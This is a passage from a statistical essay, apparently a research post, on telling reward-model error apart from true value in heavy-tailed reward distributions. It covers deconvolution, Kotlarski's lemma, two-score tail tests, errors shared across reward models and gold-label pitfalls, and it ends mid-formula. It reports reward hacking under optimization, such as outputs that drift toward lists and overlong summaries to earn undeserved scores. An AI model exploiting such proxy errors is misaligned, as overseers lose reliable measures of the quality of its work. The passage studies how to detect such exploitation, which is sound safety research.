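since an output with V above −c and X above t + c must score above t. Choose c large enough that V exceeds −c at least half the time. Then P(X > t + c) is at most twice P(U > t), so the error's tail falls at least as fast as the score's, apart from a fixed shift and a factor of 2. The same argument applies to V. Under independence, therefore, a light-tailed score requires a light-tailed true value and a light-tailed error.

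Kwa and colleagues call a light-tailed reward distribution "a strong indication that error is light-tailed". In a footnote they allow that V and X could both be heavy-tailed while the score is light-tailed, but call this unusual and don't expect it in practice. The inequality rules this case out unless V and X depend on each other.

The dependence also has to take a particular form. Whether or not V and X are independent,

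P(X > t) ≤ P(U > t/2) + P(V < −t/2),

because an output with an error above t must score above t/2 unless its true value is below −t/2. So if the score is light-tailed and the error has a heavy right tail, the true value must have a heavy left tail. Enormous errors must fall on outputs that are bad enough to cancel them.

This cannot happen if true value has a lower bound, as it does when an answer passes or fails a test, or when an expert grades it from 0 to 10. For such tasks, a light-tailed score rules out a heavy right tail in the error, even if the error and true value are dependent.

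A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how a lower bound on true value makes large errors visible in the scores. They drew 100,000 settings for an algorithm that recommends content to a user, and measured each setting with a model that underestimated how strongly past recommendations change the user's preferences. The setting with the highest measured satisfaction scored 61,099, but its actual satisfaction was only 986. The highest actual satisfaction among the draws was 56,539. Satisfaction in this simulation is never negative, so an error of about 60,000 required a score at least that large.

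El-Mhamdi and Hoang also describe a case without a floor. Developers test an algorithm on past data, but once deployed, it changes the people who use it. Test results may have no long right tail even though the consequences of deployment have long tails on both sides. An algorithm that gets ordinary test results and then does enormous damage has an enormous positive error, so the right tail of the error is essentially the left tail of the true value. They suggest that the harm from hard optimization might then depend mostly on which tail of the true value is heavier. They call the idea somewhat speculative because value and error are probably not independent here.

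Two very different outcomes can have the same distribution of scores and the same distribution of errors. Suppose the score U is standard normal and the error X = e^Z is lognormal, where Z is also standard normal, so that the true value V = U − X has a heavy left tail. If Z is independent of the score, outputs that score 5 have an average true value of 3.35, and average true value rises one for one with the score. If Z equals the score, an output that scores 5 has a true value of 5 − e^5, or about −143. The error is heavy-tailed in both cases, but selecting for high scores fails only when the error grows with the score.

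This weakens the inference that Kwa and colleagues draw from the light-tailed scores they measured. They suspect that error and value depend on each other, and without independence, light-tailed scores guarantee light-tailed errors only if true value has a lower bound.

### Assumptions that would separate the two parts

Recovering the distribution of a signal from noisy measurements is an old problem in statistics, known as deconvolution. In this setting the signal is the true value and the noise is the error. If they are independent, the characteristic function of the score is the product of theirs,

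φ_U(s) = φ_V(s)·φ_X(s).

The scores determine the product, and the problem is to find its two factors. Neumann (2007), in *Deconvolution from panel data with unknown error distribution*, treats it as obvious that single measurements cannot give consistent estimates of them if nothing else is known about the noise. Delaigle and Van Keilegom, in *Deconvolution with unknown error distribution*, review the extra assumptions that make consistent estimation possible.

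The simplest approach is to assume that the error's distribution is known and divide φ_U by φ_X. For a reward model this assumes the answer, since the tail of the error is what is in question. Delaigle and Van Keilegom warn that if a developer picks a standard distribution that is smoother than the real error, the estimate may not converge to anything well defined. They recommend assuming a Laplace error when in doubt, since it is not very smooth and gives fairly robust estimates as long as the error's variance is about right.

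That is good advice for estimating the overall shape of a distribution, but following it cannot show which part has the heavy tail. A Laplace error has an exponential tail, so anyone who assumes Laplace error and observes heavy-tailed scores will conclude that the true value is heavy-tailed, in both world A and world B.

Other methods require only that the two parts differ in smoothness. A distribution is smooth if its characteristic function falls quickly at high frequencies, which depends on the fine detail of the density rather than the weight of its tail. Suppose the error is normal with unknown variance, and the characteristic function of the true value falls more slowly than a normal one. At high enough frequencies, the normal factor dominates the decline of φ_U, so we can estimate its variance from that decline. In both world A and world B, this method gives a standard normal error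 and a Student true value. It splits the scores correctly into a normal part and a Student part, but the normal part is labeled "error" only because we assumed the error was normal. In world B that label is wrong, and collecting more scores would make the developer's estimates more precise without correcting it.

A gap in the range of true value can replace the condition on smoothness. If the error is normal and the density of V is zero over some interval, the scores identify both the error's variance and the distribution of V. Many tasks have bounded true value, so the condition on V is realistic, but assuming normal error rules out heavy-tailed error from the start.

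One approach reviewed by Delaigle and Van Keilegom assumes that the error is symmetric about zero and has a characteristic function that never vanishes, without specifying a family of distributions for it. Such an error changes the size of φ_U but not its phase, the ratio φ_U/|φ_U|, so the phase of φ_V can be recovered from the scores. Many distributions share that phase, and the method selects the one with the smallest variance. This choice is correct only if the true value is asymmetric and contains no independent symmetric component, since any such component could equally well be error. The argument for this condition is that real signals are irregular, while measurement errors, often averages of many small influences, tend to be regular and symmetric.

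Reward models fit that description poorly. People most fear one-sided errors, such as a trick that earns undeserved approval and has no counterpart that loses as much. Worlds A and B also violate the condition on true value, because true value is symmetric in both. If used there anyway, the method would attribute all the variation in scores to error, because a constant true value has the right phase and no variance.

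*Deconvolution with unknown noise distribution is possible for multivariate signals* (Gassiat, Le Corff and Lehéricy, 2020) separates true value from error without assuming a shape for the error's distribution. The method requires at least two scores for each output, U₁ = V₁ + X₁ and U₂ = V₂ + X₂. The errors X₁ and X₂ must be independent of each other and of the true values V₁ and V₂, so any dependence between the scores comes from the true values. The true values must also depend on each other in a way that leaves no independent noise hidden inside them. Under one further condition, the scores identify the distributions of value and error up to a constant shift.

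That condition restricts the tail of the true value, V. The expectation of e^(λ·V) must grow no faster than exp(B|λ|^ρ) for some constant B and some ρ below 2. A normal distribution fails because it has ρ = 2, and a heavy-tailed distribution fails because the expectation is infinite. The theorem could therefore help a developer who knows that true value is bounded and wants to learn about the error, but not one who is unsure which of the two is heavy-tailed.

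The theorem also covers repeated measurements of a single true value. *Deconvolution of repeated measurements corrupted by unknown noise* (2024) allows the expectation to grow faster but still requires it to be finite everywhere, so its theory also excludes heavy-tailed true values. Its simulations worked well for some signals with heavier tails than the theory allows, which is encouraging but does not show that such signals are identifiable from the data.

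A reward model that rates correctness and clarity separately would supply the two scores, but independent errors are harder to get. If one network computes both ratings from the same internal features, text that inflates one may well inflate the other, and the method would count the shared inflation as true value.

The estimates also improve very slowly. For a bounded signal whose density has one square-integrable derivative, Gassiat and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared error that shrinks like (log n/log log n)^(−2). Going from a thousand outputs to a million only about halves this bound. They leave an efficient and stable implementation to future work.

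All these methods also assume that value and error are independent, which Kwa and colleagues doubt. Reward data therefore give no good reason to trust any of these methods to identify which has the heavier tail. A developer could use them to see how the conclusion changes with the assumptions, but worlds A and B already show that it can change completely.

### Which tail is heavier by default?

People who discuss reward models disagree about this. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (Kwa, 2024), a post that preceded the paper, gave no guarantee for the case where true value is heavy-tailed. A critic in the comments asked what happens when true value and error are both heavy-tailed.

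Kwa replied that any outcome is possible with a KL penalty. He said the theorems show that, when selection is by a threshold and value and error are independent, the result depends on which tail is heavier. He expects error to have the heavier tail by default. His reasons are that Goodhart's law is common in the real world, that most metrics keep working only because people notice and repair their failures, and that reward hacking in reinforcement learning often produces very high scores.

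His critic expects both tails to be extremely heavy and roughly comparable. The critic also argues that without independence nobody can predict much, so almost any real outcome could be explained afterwards.

If true value and error are independent, hard selection on the proxy score would keep raising true value when their tails are comparable, at a rate set by the share w, but would be useless when the error tail is much heavier. A heavy-tailed histogram of scores is equally consistent with both cases, so collecting more scores would not help settle the disagreement.

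The reasons Kwa gives rely on evidence other than proxy scores. People identify reward hacking by looking at a high-scoring output and judging that it is bad, which is a judgment of true value. Such cases show that large errors happen, but they don't show what share of high scores are errors, because people notice and report failures more readily than deserved high scores. Kwa allows that errors may be smaller than true value if the reward model is as capable as the system it judges and developers keep updating it with new data. He also says that error will not be independent of value in practice, so the result will depend mostly on how good the outputs with extremely high errors are.

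Both positions are therefore priors, judgments about what is likely before anyone has checked the outputs. A developer who has only scores has to rely on a prior, and can reasonably hold either one.

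## What a second score of the same output can reveal

A second score of the same outputs can replace such a prior with evidence. If two reward models, or two human raters, score every output, the scores are

U₁ = V + X₁ and U₂ = V + X₂.

Two scores of the same output contain the same true value V, but each has its own error. If the errors are independent of each other and of V, anything the scores have in common comes from V. A second score therefore distinguishes world A, where true value has the heavy tail, from world B, where the error does. If the first score is 10, the second is usually also near 10 in world A and usually ordinary in world B.

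### Kotlarski's lemma

Kotlarski proved in 1967 that the joint distribution of two such scores determines the separate distributions of V, X₁ and X₂. Evdokimov and White (2011), in *Some Extensions of a Lemma of Kotlarski*, give his conditions:

- V, X₁ and X₂ are mutually independent.
- X₁ has mean zero.
- The characteristic functions of V, X₁ and X₂ are never zero.

The condition on the mean only settles where the scale of true value starts, since adding a constant to V and subtracting it from both errors leaves the scores unchanged. The formula for the characteristic function of the true value is

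φ_V(s) = exp( i·∫₀ˢ E[U₁·e^(irU₂)] / E[e^(irU₂)] dr ).

Everything on the right is an average over pairs of scores, so a developer can estimate it. The error X₁ drops out of the numerator because it has mean zero and is independent of U₂, which leaves E[V·e^(irU₂)]. The error X₂ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by φ_X₂(r), so it cancels. The remaining ratio is E[V·e^(irV)]/E[e^(irV)], and i times this ratio is the slope of log φ_V at r. Integrating the slope from 0 to s gives log φ_V(s). Dividing each score's characteristic function by φ_V then gives the characteristic function of its error.

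The formula works because the first score is an unbiased stand-in for the true value among outputs chosen by their second score. The same fact gives something more directly useful:

E[U₁ | U₂ = s] = E[V | U₂ = s].

The right-hand side is the value-given-score curve of the second score. A developer who wants only this curve can plot the average first score against the second, without using characteristic functions. In world A the plot keeps rising with s, and in world B it eventually returns to 0. This method requires only that X₁ average zero at every level of U₂, which is weaker than full independence.

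Many ordinary distributions, including the uniform, have characteristic functions with zeros. Evdokimov and White show that φ_V may have any zeros, φ_X₂ may have isolated zeros, and φ_X₁ may have zeros where its slope is not also zero. A uniform error satisfies these weaker conditions but not Kotlarski's. Their result also allows a heavy-tailed true value as long as its mean is finite, whereas the method of Gassiat and colleagues excludes one.

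Evdokimov and White also give a version that requires the density of X₁ to fall at least as fast as some exponential in both tails, but places no conditions on characteristic functions. This version suits an economist who knows that one instrument's errors are all small. A developer testing whether a reward model's error is heavy-tailed can use it only if the other measurement's error is known to be light-tailed.

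### Why an estimated density can miss the far tail

The lemma describes what an unlimited sample would reveal. How quickly real estimates improve depends on how smooth the distributions are.

If the two errors have the same distribution and are symmetric about zero, the difference U₁ − U₂ = X₁ − X₂ has the characteristic function φ_X(s)². *On Deconvolution with Repeated Measurements* (Delaigle, Hall and Meister, 2008) therefore estimates φ_X(s) by the square root of the average of cos(s(U₁ − U₂)), then removes the error from the scores as if its distribution were known. If φ_V falls like |s|^(−β) and φ_X like |s|^(−α), with β > α + 1/2, the resulting estimator of V's density is as good, to leading order, as one that uses the true error distribution and 2n outputs with one score each. Its mean squared error at a point then shrinks like n^(−2(β−1)/(2(α+β)−1)). For a Laplace error (α = 2) and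 β = 3, this is n^(−4/9), so a thousand times as many outputs reduce it about 22-fold.

But reward models may well have one-sided errors, in which case a developer has to use Kotlarski's formula. Li and Vuong first turned it into an estimator in 1998, but their convergence rates assumed bounded variables whose characteristic functions never vanish. Delaigle and colleagues knew of no distribution with both properties. In *Density deconvolution from repeated measurements without symmetry assumption on the errors*, Comte and Kappus (2014) dropped the boundedness assumption and obtained faster rates in most cases. But with normal errors and a less smooth true value, the squared error still shrinks only like a power of log n. For example, if φ_V falls like s^(−2), going from a thousand outputs to a million divides their bound on the squared error by 2.8.

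Their rates also assume a finite fourth moment, which a power law with index 3 does not have. Kurisu and Otsu's *On the Uniform Convergence of Deconvolution Estimators from Repeated Measurements* requires slightly more than two finite moments, so its results cover worlds A and B. It bounds the largest error of the estimated density, but only over the range from −1/h to 1/h, where h is a smoothing bandwidth that must shrink slowly. Ignoring constants, its conditions keep 1/h below about 1.6 for a million outputs in either world, and below about 2.5 for a trillion. The heavy tail makes a practical difference only at scores of 5 and above, which this range does not reach. The estimator may do better than its guarantee, but that possibility is not a reliable basis for conclusions about the tail.

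Even a very accurate density estimate would not show whether the tail is heavy, because its error is measured in absolute terms and the density far out is tiny. For example, a mixture that draws from a standard normal distribution 99.9 per cent of the time, and otherwise from a Student distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, is heavy-tailed, yet its density differs from the normal density by less than 0.0001 everywhere. Confidence bands have the same limitation. *Uniform confidence bands in deconvolution with unknown error distribution* (2016) constructs bands meant to contain the whole density with a chosen probability, including for repeated measurements with symmetric errors. Such a band could rule out a light tail only where it is narrower than the density's height.

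### Testing the difference between the scores

A developer who cares only about the tail can skip the density. The simplest test looks at the difference U₁ − U₂ = X₁ − X₂, which contains no true value. If it has a heavy tail, so does at least one of the errors, because

P(U₁ − U₂ > t) ≤ P(X₁ > t/2) + P(X₂ < −t/2).

This holds no matter how the errors and the true value depend on each other. It does not show whether the first model enormously overrates some outputs or the second enormously underrates them. If the difference has light tails and the two errors are independent, then both errors are light-tailed, by the argument the previous section applied to value and error.

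The true value cancels in the difference between two scores only if both express it in the same unit. Scores are commonly divided by their standard deviations, but this does not ensure a shared unit. Suppose the true value V has variance 1 and the errors have variances 1 and 3. After the division, the first score contains 0.71·V and the second 0.50·V, so their difference contains 0.21·V. A heavy-tailed true value would then give the difference a heavy tail even if both errors were normal.

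A reward model trained on comparisons can also add any constant to all its scores for a prompt, because the usual training objective depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023, *Helping or Herding?*). A developer can remove these constants by subtracting each model's average score for the prompt before comparing the models.

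### Testing whether both scores are extreme together

A different test asks how often the second score exceeds a high threshold t when the first one does. Suppose that V, X₁ and X₂ are independent and have power-law tails with the same index a, and that both errors have the constant c_X. The first score exceeds t with a probability of about (c_V + c_X)·t^(−a). Both scores exceed t if V does, which has a probability of about c_V·t^(−a), or if both errors do, which has a probability of only c_X²·t^(−2a). Therefore

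P(U₂ > t | U₁ > t) → c_V / (c_V + c_X),

which is the share w of extreme scores that outputs owe to their true value. If the true value has the heavier power-law tail, the limit is 1, and if the errors do, it is 0.

Take a = 3, c_V = 1 and c_X = 3. Among a billion outputs, about 4,000 have a first score above 100, about 1,000 of them because their true value is high. Those 1,000 also have second scores above 100, and the other 3,000 almost never do, so about one quarter of the high first scores are repeated. With c_V = 3 and c_X = 1, about 4,000 outputs again have a first score above 100, but about 3,000 of them also have a second score above 100. If the errors have no heavy left tail, the difference test counts the remaining outputs, since U₁ − U₂ is above 100 for about 3,000 outputs in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

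Selection can still be useful when the limit is 0, because average true value grows without limit if the gap between the indices is below 1. How fast the chance falls shows the size of the gap. If a_V is between a_X and 2a_X, the chance falls like t^(−(a_V − a_X)) as the threshold t rises, so a tenfold increase in t divides the chance by about 3 if the gap is 0.5 and by 10 if the gap is 1.

The limit can also be 0 because nothing is heavy-tailed. Finance researchers met this problem when modelling a stock's return as a multiple of the market's return plus independent noise. *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* derives a formula for how often the stock and the market are extreme together. For power laws with equal indices and a multiple of 1, the formula reduces to the same share, c_V/(c_V + c_X). *Hedging Extreme Co-Movements* states that the limit is above 0 only if the market's return has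 a power-law tail no thinner than the noise's tail.

For example, if V and both errors are standard normal, 13 per cent of outputs in the top 1 per cent by first score are also in the top 1 per cent by second score. For the top one in a million, the share falls to about half a per cent. Yet the expected true value is half the score at every level, so selection works well. The difference test resolves the ambiguity here, since U₁ − U₂ is normal.

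*Investigating Extreme Dependences* goes further and states, too broadly, that the limit is 0 whenever the common factor's tail falls faster than every power law, whatever the noise. A lognormal true value has such a tail, but with normal errors the limit is 1, because lognormal values that exceed a high threshold usually exceed it by far more than a normal error is likely to subtract.

### Errors that both scores share

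Now suppose that both models overrate the same outputs, perhaps because both learned that long answers are good. Write C for the shared error and E₁ and E₂ for what remains of each error:

U₁ = V + C + E₁ and U₂ = V + C + E₂.

V + C now takes the role V had before, so every method in this section counts C as true value. Kotlarski's formula returns the distribution of V + C, and the difference between the two scores contains neither V nor C. An output with an enormous C gets an extreme score from both models, just as a discovery would.

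In the example with c_V = 1 and c_X = 3, if two thirds of the error's tail constant belongs to C, the second score exceeds the threshold in three quarters of the cases where the first does, but true value accounts for only one quarter. A developer who took three quarters as true value's share would expect outputs that score above 100 to be worth about 112 on average, when they are worth about 37.

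The last two columns of this table show what the tests would find in a very large sample:

| True value | Separate errors | Shared error | Tail of U₁ − U₂ | Limit of P(U₂ > t given U₁ > t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| power law | normal | none | light | 1 |
| normal | power law | none | heavy | 0 |
| power law | power law, same index | none | heavy | c_V/(c_V + c_X) |
| normal | normal | none | light | 0 |
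| normal | normal | power law | light | 1 |

The first and last rows have the same test results, but hard selection finds excellent outputs in one case and achieves nothing in the other.

More models of the same kind don't help tell error apart from true quality. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for any number of models. If we add any function of the output that averages zero to true quality and subtract it from every model's error, all the scores stay the same, and so does the disagreement between models.

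The tests are therefore more reliable when they reveal error than when they find none. If the difference between the two scores is heavy-tailed, at least one model's error must be heavy-tailed, even if the models also share errors. A shared error that pushes both scores up would make them extreme together more often, so it cannot explain why the second score is rarely extreme when the first is. But the second model may be too weak to recognize a brilliant answer, in which case the enormous error is its underestimate and the first model was right. Somebody has to examine the outputs on which the scores disagree to determine which model is wrong.

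### How much error reward models share

Eisenstein and colleagues trained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each copy. On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate. But when one of them selected outputs by best-of-N, reward models built on the same pretrained copy rated the winners higher than those built on other copies did. One would expect this if reward models inherit errors from a common base model.

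Reward models with different pretraining seeds still shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues averaged the scores of five such models and trained assistants to maximize the average. About half of the answers were lists, compared with 8 per cent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and lost their numbers when it was for factual consistency. The individual reward models produced similar shifts, so averaging could not remove them. An evaluator can also inherit errors from its training data. A larger T5 model trained on the same preference data detected less reward hacking than a prompted PaLM 2 model that had never seen those data.

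According to Eisenstein and colleagues, an earlier study by Coste and colleagues was more optimistic about ensembles but used synthetic preference labels instead of human ones. The ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues tested helped but did not solve the problem. In one best-of-N summarization test, the outputs beat the original model's 85.3 per cent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with five reward models built from the same pretrained copy, and 90 per cent with five built from different pretrained copies.

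Reward models clearly don't share all of their error. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data, using the same frozen Gemma-2B-IT network, so only their final scoring layers differed. Their scores for the same answer had variances from 3 to 14. Part of this spread may come from the arbitrary constant each model adds to all its scores for a prompt, which doesn't affect selection. All ten models could also share errors caused by distortions in the frozen network's features.

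Afrin and Shihab measured the shared part more directly. If J models have equally variable errors with an average correlation ρ, averaging their scores is as precise as averaging those of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. Four reward models from three families (two DeBERTa models, one Gemma and one Mistral) were together as precise as about 1.5 independent ones, which implies an average correlation a little above one half. This estimate could be too high or too low because they measured error against another learned reward model. They show that independent noise in such a reference looks exactly like shared error, which would raise the estimate. If the reference makes the same mistakes as the four models, subtracting its score hides those mistakes and could lower the estimate.

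Their test on school mathematics problems avoids this difficulty by comparing final answers with known solutions. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and five reward models scored them. About 37 per cent of the problems had at least one correct answer, but choosing by the average of the five scores found one for only 10 per cent. That was still 2.8 percentage points better than using single reward models. CARE, a method that tries to model shared distortions without external labels, did no better than the plain average. Because the generator was weak and produced so few correct answers, the test is limited evidence about reward models applied to stronger systems.

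Larger surveys of language models also find correlated errors. Afrin and Shihab report that Kohli (2026) found nine frontier judges from seven families to be worth about two independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially correlated errors among 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another, with stronger correlation among the more accurate models. Replacing a weak second model with a better one may therefore make its errors less independent of the first model's. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

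These correlations describe typical errors, and extreme errors could be shared more or less often. The lists and overlong summaries reported by Eisenstein and colleagues are more relevant to hard selection, because they emerged under optimization. They suggest that the errors most worth exploiting are often shared, although none of these studies measured the tails of the errors.

### Which second measurements are plausibly independent

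A second measurement can be imprecise as long as its errors have different causes from those of the first. Afrin and Shihab consider two measurements of quality most credible when they work by different mechanisms, such as an exact answer check and a held-out judge. A persuasive style may inflate a reward model's score, but it can't make a wrong number match the answer key. Running a program on hidden tests offers similar protection, though the tests may miss some faults.

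If two reward models both give an output a high score, their agreement is weaker evidence of true value when both learned from people who like long and confident answers, even if the models come from different companies. The same is true when a reward model agrees with a human rater who judges as quickly as the people who supplied its training data. Errors in an expert's score are more likely to differ from the reward model's if the expert has time to verify claims, as are errors in a score based on an experiment that tries out the proposed idea.

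Choosing judges from different model families is not enough to ensure that their errors are independent. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If each score were the true value plus an independent error, the correlation could not be negative, because the scores would be related only through the true value they share. Unless the negative correlation is due to chance, at least one of these assumptions fails on the open-ended prompts.

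The checks that are most credibly independent often have only a few possible results, such as pass and fail. The test for joint extremes does not apply to such results, and Kotlarski's conditions fail too. On a scale from 0 to 10, a perfect output can be underrated but not overrated, so an error with mean zero cannot be independent of true value unless it is always zero. The check's average result at each reward-model score is still informative, and it equals the value-given-score curve if the check's own errors average zero at every score.

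## What a gold label must measure

A developer can estimate the error X = U − V by subtracting each output's gold label for true value V from its proxy score U, then examine the tails of V and X separately. But if the label is in the wrong unit, has a limited range or contains errors of its own, the subtraction can count true value as error or hide real error. Either mistake can change which of the two seems to have the heavy tail.

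### The unit of the score

The standard training method that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes uses the Bradley–Terry model. This model assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(U_A − U_B))).

Training depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so it leaves a constant c(x) undetermined for each prompt x, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves. If c(x) is 10 for one prompt in a hundred and 0 for the rest, 1 per cent of all outputs seem to have errors near 10, although c(x) gives no answer an advantage over other answers to the same prompt.

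Subtracting each prompt's average score removes the constant but spreads a large error in one answer's score to the other answers. With four answers to a prompt, an error of 40 on one of them raises the average by 10, so that error shrinks to 30 and the other three answers seem to have errors of −10. Subtracting the median largely avoids this.

The size of one unit of score is arbitrary too. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one by assuming, among other things, logistic noise with a scale of 1. Under this convention, a score difference of 1 means raters prefer the better answer 73 per cent of the time. If more careful raters compare the same two answers and prefer the better one 95 per cent of the time, the difference becomes 2.9.

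A developer therefore has to estimate the conversion between score and label by fitting

U = a + bV + X,

with a separate a for each prompt. If the estimate of b is wrong, some of V stays in the residual. Suppose the true value has the tail P(V > t) = t^(−3) for t above 1, the error is standard normal, and the correct b is 1. A developer who uses 0.95 is left with the residual X + 0.05V. The second term exceeds t with probability (t/0.05)^(−3), or t^(−3)/8,000:

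| Level t | P(X > t) | P(0.05V > t) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 in a million | 2.0 in a million |
| 4.7 | 1.3 in a million | 1.2 in a million |
| 6 | 0.001 in a million | 0.58 in a million |

Beyond about 4.7, true value dominates the residual's tail, so heavy-tailed value looks like heavy-tailed error. If the developer uses 1.05 instead, the residual is X − 0.05V and the heavy tail appears on the left, as if the reward model badly underrated some outputs.

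An error of 0.05 in b would seldom mislead anyone, because true value would dominate the residual only at sizes that a few outputs in a million reach. If b is off by 0.5, however, true value dominates above about 2.3, a level that about 1 per cent of normal errors exceed. A few thousand labels would then show a convincing but false heavy tail.

Errors of that size are possible if different prompts need different slopes. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer as

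η + β·(difference in true value),

where β measures how much attention the rater gives to the comparison and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for familiar formats. If β is the same everywhere and there are no defaults, the fitted score is β times the true value. Defaults that attach to individual answers simply add a bias to the score. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate true value, attention and defaults. In a dataset of perceptual comparisons, the slope of people's choices varied sixfold from one evaluator to another. Judging language-model answers is a different task, but the result is a reason to doubt that one b fits all prompts and raters.

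When attention varies from pair to pair, there may be no correct b. Xing gives an example in which raters favour the better answer in every pair, yet the fitted scores rank the answers wrongly. In a similar case, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and attention is proportional to 1 for A against B, 5 for B against C, and 0.5 for A against C. The log-odds are then proportional to 1, 5 and 1. If all preferences are close to even, the fitted scores are proportional to 0.67 for A, 1.33 for B and −2 for C, which puts B above A. A developer who builds "gold" labels from hurried comparisons could introduce the same mistake into the labels meant to detect it.

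A power-law tail has the same index in any unit, so 0.05V has index 3 just as V does. But the unit affects how much each part contributes to the tail. *Shape without scale* (Qi, 2026) finds a similar division when estimating crash risk from near-misses in traffic. If a sensor distorts the measured severity, the data can still determine the shape of the tail near a crash, but not its scale. Qi constructs two models with identical observable data whose true scales differ by 78 per cent, so telling them apart requires outside information. For a reward model, that information could come from reference answers whose value in the label's unit is already known.

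### Ratings with a highest and a lowest grade

Experts often grade answers from 1 to 7. If the true value can exceed 7, the label is at best min(V, 7), and subtraction gives

U − min(V, 7) = X + max(V − 7, 0).

The excess above 7 moves into the apparent error. An answer worth 50 that the reward model correctly scores at 50 appears to have an error of 43. With the same power-law value and normal error as before, the excess has the tail (7 + t)^(−3), which is larger than the normal error's tail beyond t = 3.1. About one output in a thousand has an excess that large, so this mistake shows up much sooner than an error of 0.05 in b.

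A capped label can still distinguish discoveries from blunders if the developer doesn't subtract it. In the earlier example, value and error are independent and have power-law tails with index 3, and true value accounts for a quarter of the scores above 100. About a quarter of those outputs would get a 7 and nearly all the others would get ordinary grades, so the share of 7s estimates true value's share of the extreme scores. This works less well if errors tend to be largest on good answers, because a 7 shows only that an answer is worth at least 7. An answer worth 8 with an error of 92 would look like a discovery worth 100.

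The lowest grade can hide large errors. If a harmful answer has a true value of −50 and gets a reward score of 2, the error is 52. But if the lowest grade an expert can give is 1, the error appears to be only 1. The earlier argument for ruling out heavy-tailed error when scores are light-tailed requires a limit on how much harm an answer can do, which a grading scale doesn't provide.

Rounding grades to whole numbers is harmless by comparison, because it changes each label by at most half a point, and a bounded change cannot turn a light tail into a heavy one.

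### Noise in the label

A careful expert also makes mistakes, so the label is really G = V + e, where e is the rater's error. Once the units agree, subtraction gives

U − G = X − e.

A heavy right tail in U − G may come from the reward model overrating some outputs or from the raters badly underrating some. Suppose the reward model's error X is standard normal, and the raters' error e follows a Student distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to one fifth of its usual width. The raters are then much more precise than the reward model for typical outputs, but their errors dominate the tail of U − G beyond about 3.5.

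Label noise also biases the estimate of b. If the noise e is independent of the true value V and the reward-model error, an ordinary least-squares fit of scores on noisy labels multiplies the slope by Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(e)). The Pareto true value in the examples has variance 0.75, so independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 reduces the fitted slope from 1 to 0.95, the same mistake as in the table above. Collecting more labels of the same kind narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the bias.

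Two independent labels, G₁ and G₂, fix both problems. The ratio Cov(U, G₂)/Cov(G₁, G₂) gives the correct slope because both covariances contain the variance of V and neither contains the variance of the noise. The difference G₁ − G₂ contains only the raters' errors, so its tail shows whether those errors could explain the heavy tail in U − G. But mistakes the raters share cancel out of this difference, just as shared errors cancel out of the difference between two reward models.

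Noise that averages zero at every score doesn't change the value-given-score curve, even when it makes the subtraction unreliable. Inattention is a bigger problem because it doesn't average out. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are equally good from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, though raters split nearly evenly on both. A gold label should detect hidden differences, such as a subtle flaw in a persuasive answer. The number of comparisons needed to tell which answer is better grows like 1/(β²δ²), where β is the raters' attention and δ is the difference in true value. Raters with one tenth of the attention need a hundred times as many comparisons, and with zero attention no number is enough.

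### Gold labels made by another model

Developers can save money by letting a larger reward model supply the gold labels. Its label is V + X_G, so subtracting it from the reward V + X leaves X − X_G, the difference between the two models' errors. If both errors have variance 1 and correlation ρ, this difference has variance 2(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, close to the average correlation that Afrin and Shihab estimated for four reward models, the variance is 1, which matches the variance of X only by coincidence. Half of it would come from the gold model's error, and the part of the error that the two models share would cancel out.

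If the gold label and the proxy share errors, comparing them misses the shared error, which can contain the entire heavy tail. A gold model too weak to recognize brilliant answers causes the opposite mistake, making heavy-tailed value look like heavy-tailed error in the proxy.

Model-made labels are legitimate in a simulation that defines a larger model's score as true value. Subtracting the label from the reward then gives the exact error, but only in the simulation. A developer would need separate evidence that true value outside the simulation has a similar tail.

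### When an answer is either right or wrong

A unit test or an answer key avoids most of these problems. It sets V to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so true value can't have a heavy tail, and comparing the tails of V and X makes little sense. The useful comparison is between the scores of right answers and the scores of wrong ones. If p₁ and p₀ are their densities and μ is the overall share of right answers, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an answer with score s is right:

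[μ/(1 − μ)] · [p₁(s)/p₀(s)].

Gui and colleagues show that when the logarithm of each group's density falls like a power of s, the group with the smaller power dominates this ratio at extreme scores. If the powers are equal, the more widely spread group dominates. The groups' average scores matter only if the powers and spreads are both equal.

So wrong answers can get the highest scores even without a heavy tail. Suppose half of all answers are right, with normally distributed scores of mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the wrong answers have Laplace scores with mean 0 and scale 1, which have light, exponential tails. Of the answers that score 4, 96 per cent are right. That share falls to 78 per cent at a score of 6, 23 per cent at 7 and under 1 per cent at 8. Only about one answer in 4,000 scores above 7, so a test with a few hundred answers would probably not reveal the problem.

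Yano and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest of many draws, to compare the highest-scoring right answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. If a share p of answers is right, N draws contain about pN right answers and (1 − p)N wrong ones. As N grows, the probability that best-of-N picks a right answer can approach 1, 0 or some value in between.

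For normal scores, the highest of m draws is about μ + σ√(2 log m), where μ is now the mean score and σ its standard deviation. The best right answer (c) therefore leads the best wrong answer (w) by about

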